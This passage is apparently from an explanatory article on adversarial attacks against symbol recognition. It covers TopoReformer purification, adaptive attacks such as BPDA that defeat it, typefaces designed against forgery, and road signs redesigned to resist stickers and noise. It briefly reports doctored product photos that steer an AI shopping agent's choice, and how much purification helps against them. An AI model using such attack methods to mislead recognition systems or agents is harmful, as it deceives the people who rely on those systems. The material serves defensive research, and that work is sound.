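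Many symbols have the same number of pieces and holes, such as O and D, which are both one piece with one hole. Among plain printed capitals, B has two holes, six letters have one and the other 19 have none, so 186 of the 325 possible pairs have identical counts, including E and F, and I and L. A 3 can also become a 5 without gaining or losing a hole. But a single white pixel can break a thin ring and remove the hole from a 0 that people still read easily. Attackers can also target such features, as *Topo-ADV* (2026) does with three-dimensional shapes made of points.

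### What TopoReformer preserves

*TopoReformer* (Kumar, Aravinthakashan and colleagues, 2025) cleans characters with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it from them. A second network, the Reformer, then adjusts the rebuilt image to suit the classifier. Both networks train only on unaltered images. Kumar and colleagues argue that attacks disturb nearby pixels but leave strokes and loops intact, so an autoencoder that preserves topology should filter out the attack.

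However, their topological loss doesn't count the strokes or loops of a character. It comes from Moor, Horn and colleagues (2019), in *Topological Autoencoders*, and it treats each image in a training batch as a single point:

$$L_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\big\|A_X[\pi_X] - A_Z[\pi_X]\big\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big\|A_Z[\pi_Z] - A_X[\pi_Z]\big\|^2$$

$A_X$ contains the distances between the images, and $A_Z$ the distances between their compressed versions. $\pi_X$ and $\pi_Z$ select the distances that matter for connecting the points. In the experiments by Moor and colleagues, these are the links of the shortest network that joins all the points. Suppose two images of a 0 are 2 apart, and an image of an 8 is 5 from one and 6 from the other. The shortest network uses the links of length 2 and 5, and the first half of the loss is zero if those links have the same lengths after compression.

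A "piece" in this calculation is a cluster of images, not a stroke. If an 8 lost one of its holes, the loss function would measure only the movement of a single point. The trials therefore test whether preserving the layout of a dataset helps, and they provide little evidence about restoring the holes and strokes of a glyph.

### Results with and without cleaning

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on MNIST digits and EMNIST letters. Without an attack, the classifiers kept about 98% accuracy on digits and 94% on letters. For attacked images, the researchers report F1, which combines the share of each class's images that the classifier finds with the share of its answers for that class that are right. The table gives the results for the stronger setting of each attack.

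| Attack | Digits, not cleaned | Digits, cleaned | Letters, not cleaned | Letters, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method, ε = 0.01 | 96.6% | 97.5% | 72.6% | 84.4% |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 96.6% | 97.6% | 72.7% | 83.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 4.3% | 75.2% | 33.9% | 68.8% |

The first two attacks barely affected the digits, since their budget was 0.01 rather than the usual 0.3. The benefit was clearer on the letters, but the full method wasn't always the best there. Under PGD, a simpler version did better, scoring 89.5% without the module that feeds the compressed description into the Reformer.

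The gains under the Carlini–Wagner attack are much larger, but almost any processing can disturb the tiny changes this attack makes. If the attacker didn't know about the cleaning, the result shows only that the cleaning disrupts an attack that wasn't designed to get past it.

### Attackers who know about the cleaning

An attacker who knows about the cleaning can treat the cleaner and the classifier as one network and look for changes that still fool the classifier after cleaning. Kumar and colleagues tried two techniques for this. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many random versions of the process. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) replaces any step that blocks the gradient with a smooth substitute, as the CAPTCHA researchers did with rounding. The table shows attack success rates.

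| Attack | Digits, not cleaned | Digits, cleaned | Letters, not cleaned | Letters, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EOT | 99.1% | 9.2% | 97.7% | 28.3% |
| EOT and BPDA | 99.7% | 36.6% | 98.7% | 44.3% |
| BPDA | 99.6% | 81.1% | 95.3% | 84.5% |

An attacker can choose whichever method works best, so the last row matters most. The cleaning stopped fewer than one in five BPDA attacks.

The combined attack oddly did worse than BPDA alone, even though an attacker who gains nothing from averaging can leave it out. Poor settings are a likely reason, but Kumar and colleagues suggest that the topological loss makes the network smooth overall but not in fine detail, which BPDA exploits. The jump in success from 9% to 81% suggests that the defence only hides gradients, although they take the good result under EOT as a sign that it does more. These rates also can't be compared with results at a fixed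 budget, because they chose the attack strength by raising it until the unprotected classifier failed.

Other cleaning methods also work less well when the attacker plans for them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on an AI shopping agent in which JPEG compression cut an attack's success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%. The rate rose to 53.3% when the attacker took the compression into account. Keeping the cleaning method secret may not help much, because in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), attacks designed to survive one method also worked against others.

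### Words and pages

TopoReformer did not work on whole words. Kumar and colleagues explain that images of words lack the consistent geometric structure of single characters, such as the ring of an O, because a word can have any length and any sequence of shapes. They therefore cut each word into characters, padded them to the same size, centred and cleaned them, and put the word back together.

They tested this version, without the Reformer, on five text readers against FAWA, the attack that hides its changes in a watermark. The attack's success rates fell from nearly 100% to between 44% and 88%. Rosetta had the lowest rate, 44%, and its character accuracy rose from 70% to 86%. The attack targeted only the readers, and the researchers don't report one that also took the cleaning into account.

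Splitting words into characters also brings back the risk of cutting a line of text in the wrong place. An attacker could fill the gap between the letters in "rn", and if the software then read them as one character, the cleaner might turn them into an "m".

Diffusion purifiers can process larger images. They add random noise to drown out the attack, then use an image-generating model to remove the noise. Lin and colleagues measured how much this lowers accuracy on questions about text in unattacked photographs. Shrinking each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels, the size the model was built for, lowered accuracy by 35.7 percentage points. Cleaning overlapping tiles at full resolution lowered it by only 4.0 points, but this required a vote over 20 cleaned copies. Averaging the scores of four copies lowered it by 10.8 points. Losing fine detail can harm text more than a picture of a cat, because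 a small letter may depend on a few pixels.

The same purifier was tested on web-shop pages where the attack altered a product photo to make an AI agent choose that product. With the purifier, the agent chose correctly in 85% of cases. With simple methods that did no more harm to unattacked pages than the purifier did, such as JPEG compression, it chose correctly in at most 40%. The attacker in this comparison didn't know about the purifier, and the attack was on photographs rather than text.

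### Typefaces made for machines

Banks and typeface designers changed symbols to suit machines long before anyone studied adversarial examples. The numbers along the bottom of US checks use E-13B, a 1950s typeface for magnetic ink. Its unevenly thick strokes make each character produce a different signal in a magnetic reader. OCR-A, from 1968, has simple, distinct shapes for optical readers. Both typefaces were meant to prevent accidental errors.

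German number plates are a closer precedent because their designer also had forgers in mind. Thieves had used tape or white paint to turn one character into another, such as F into E, according to Print's *FE-Schrift*. Karlgeorg Hoefer designed a replacement typeface between 1978 and 1980, and Germany has used it on plates since 1994. The German National Library's *FE-Schrift* says the typeface was meant to be hard to forge and easy for machines to read, and that every letter has its own shape instead of sharing parts with others. Devroye writes in *FE Schrift* that a black marker can no longer turn a P into an R or a 3 into an 8.

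On the small grid in the theory section, adding a bottom bar turns an F into an E because the two letters are otherwise identical. If their stems and upper bars differed, the same bar would produce a shape that is neither letter. Redesigning the letters this way increases $\varepsilon^*$, the smallest change that gives a symbol a new valid label, and training cannot increase it. The redesign doesn't by itself stop faint noise that fools only software.

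The distinct shapes make the typeface less attractive. According to Devroye, in *German numberplates font*, the designer Erik Spiekermann dislikes it because its letters have no relationship to each other. That lack of relationship also makes the letters hard to forge.

### New pictograms and colours for road signs

In 2024, a team in Tel Aviv redesigned road signs while training the model that reads them. They kept the usual red-bordered circles for prohibitions and red-bordered triangles for warnings, but changed the pictograms inside and their colours. The trial covered seven pictograms and 22,050 computer-generated images.

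The team first collected five alternative drawings of each pictogram from the internet. They adversarially trained five networks with each drawing and kept the one that gave the highest average robust accuracy. They then searched for the colours and the network's weights together:

$$\min_{\theta,\,c}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L\big(f_\theta(g(c_y, t) + \delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $g$ draws a sign of class $y$ with pictogram colour $c_y$ under conditions $t$, such as blur or darkness. The attack searches for the allowed change $\delta$ that most raises the loss. Ordinary adversarial training adjusts only the weights $\theta$, but the new method also shifts each colour slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The team rewrote the software that adds blur and darkness so that gradients could pass through it to the colours.

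They tested one attack that changed each colour value by up to 8/255 and another that placed four stickers covering about 5% of the image. The table compares adversarially trained networks on the original and redesigned signs.

| Network and attack | No attack, original | No attack, redesigned | Attacked, original | Attacked, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, noise | 87.8% | 93.5% | 49.3% | 74.4% |
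| MobileNet, noise | 77.3% | 89.3% | 28.1% | 60.6% |
| VGG, noise | 88.0% | 93.3% | 48.6% | 73.9% |
| ResNet, stickers | 95.8% | 97.1% | 67.5% | 83.9% |
| MobileNet, stickers | 92.5% | 95.6% | 45.3% | 69.9% |

Networks trained from scratch on the finished designs did almost as well, within about three percentage points under noise. The signs themselves are therefore easier to protect, and the gain doesn't depend on the network developed alongside them.

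Colour contributed more than the new drawings. The colours found by the search tended to be extreme, such as pure red or pure blue, but assigning seven extreme colours to the seven signs at random worked less well than changing the drawings alone. There are only eight such extremes, including white, while the standard German dataset has 43 classes of sign. A full set of signs would have to share colours or use more similar ones, so the gain might shrink.

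The team also tested whether people could read the new signs. After excluding ten participants with unusually low scores, they had 108 people who each classified 14 images. Average accuracy was 94% for the original signs, 93% for those designed to resist stickers and 90% for those designed to resist noise. Only the difference between the original and noise-resistant signs was statistically significant.

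Participants first saw a legend with all seven signs, then chose from seven answers. The results show that people can learn the new signs quickly, but a driver has to recognise a sign at a glance without a legend. Excluding the lowest scorers could also hide people who found the new designs difficult. The team did not specifically test colour-blind people, although colour provided most of the benefit.

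### Spreading the label across the sign

Stickers are effective partly because only a small part of a sign distinguishes it from others. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, measured this with PatchCleanser, a defence that covers different parts of an image with one or two masks and checks the network's answers. If all 666 combinations give the right label, the image is certified, meaning that no single sticker up to a certain size can change the final answer. An ordinary network's error rate was between 50% and 59% when one mask covered the centre of a sign, compared with about 3% when the mask was at the border. The speed limits 30, 50 and 80 look the same without their digits, and the defence could not certify any of the 651 speed-limit images.

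Saxena and colleagues left the signs unchanged and trained the network on masked images. For stickers covering 2.4% of the image, certified accuracy rose from 4.8% to 60.0%, while accuracy with the defence on unattacked images fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. The network presumably learned to use the parts of the symbol that remain visible. Training cannot help it tell two signs apart if the masks hide every difference between them.

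A redesign can remove this limit by repeating the label all over the sign. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, in *Unadversarial Examples*, had already designed objects that networks recognise with high confidence. Yang (2024), in *RED*, gave each class of road sign its own background, a grid of coloured squares. The software classifies many small parts of the sign separately and takes a vote. With only 13% of the image visible, it correctly classified 50% of ordinary US signs and 96% of signs with a three-by-three grid.

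With a sticker covering 30% of the image, an undefended network read 10% of the US signs and 2% of the German ones correctly. The new backgrounds and the vote together raised accuracy to 95% and 99%. Voting on ordinary signs gave 63% and 87%, so the vote accounted for much of the gain on German signs. Some attacks were also weak against voting, since accuracy on ordinary German signs rose from 84% without an attack to 91% with a sticker covering 10% of the image. A better test used several small stickers designed to affect more of the votes. On printed versions of the redesigned signs, photographed outdoors, accuracy was still between 94% and 98%.

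The coloured squares work rather like a barcode, and the network may rely on them more than on the digits. If someone painted 80 over the 30 on such a sign, drivers would read 80 while the software might still read 30, the limit the road authority intended.

### Costs and limits of redesign

Drivers also have to read signs with these backgrounds. According to guidance from the US National Academies, adding information to a sign often makes it harder to read or understand, and every new design should be tested on a representative group of drivers. The Federal Highway Administration tested the daytime visibility and comprehension of all 85 symbols in the US sign manual, then measured reaction times and legibility at a glance for 18 of them. The redesigned signs would need similar tests.

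Replacing road signs is slow, so cars would have to read both old and new designs for years, and an attacker could choose an old sign. Number plates may be a better place to start, because drivers get new ones when they register a car. The Tel Aviv team also suggests plates, because they face fewer economic and policy constraints. Icons on a screen are even easier to change, since a software update can replace them all at once.

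Redesigning symbols can't help with handwriting, because nobody controls how people write a 4 or a 9. The letters that Kataoka and colleagues generated to resist attacks could only be used in print. A bank can redesign the printed parts of a check, but not the amount a customer writes by hand.
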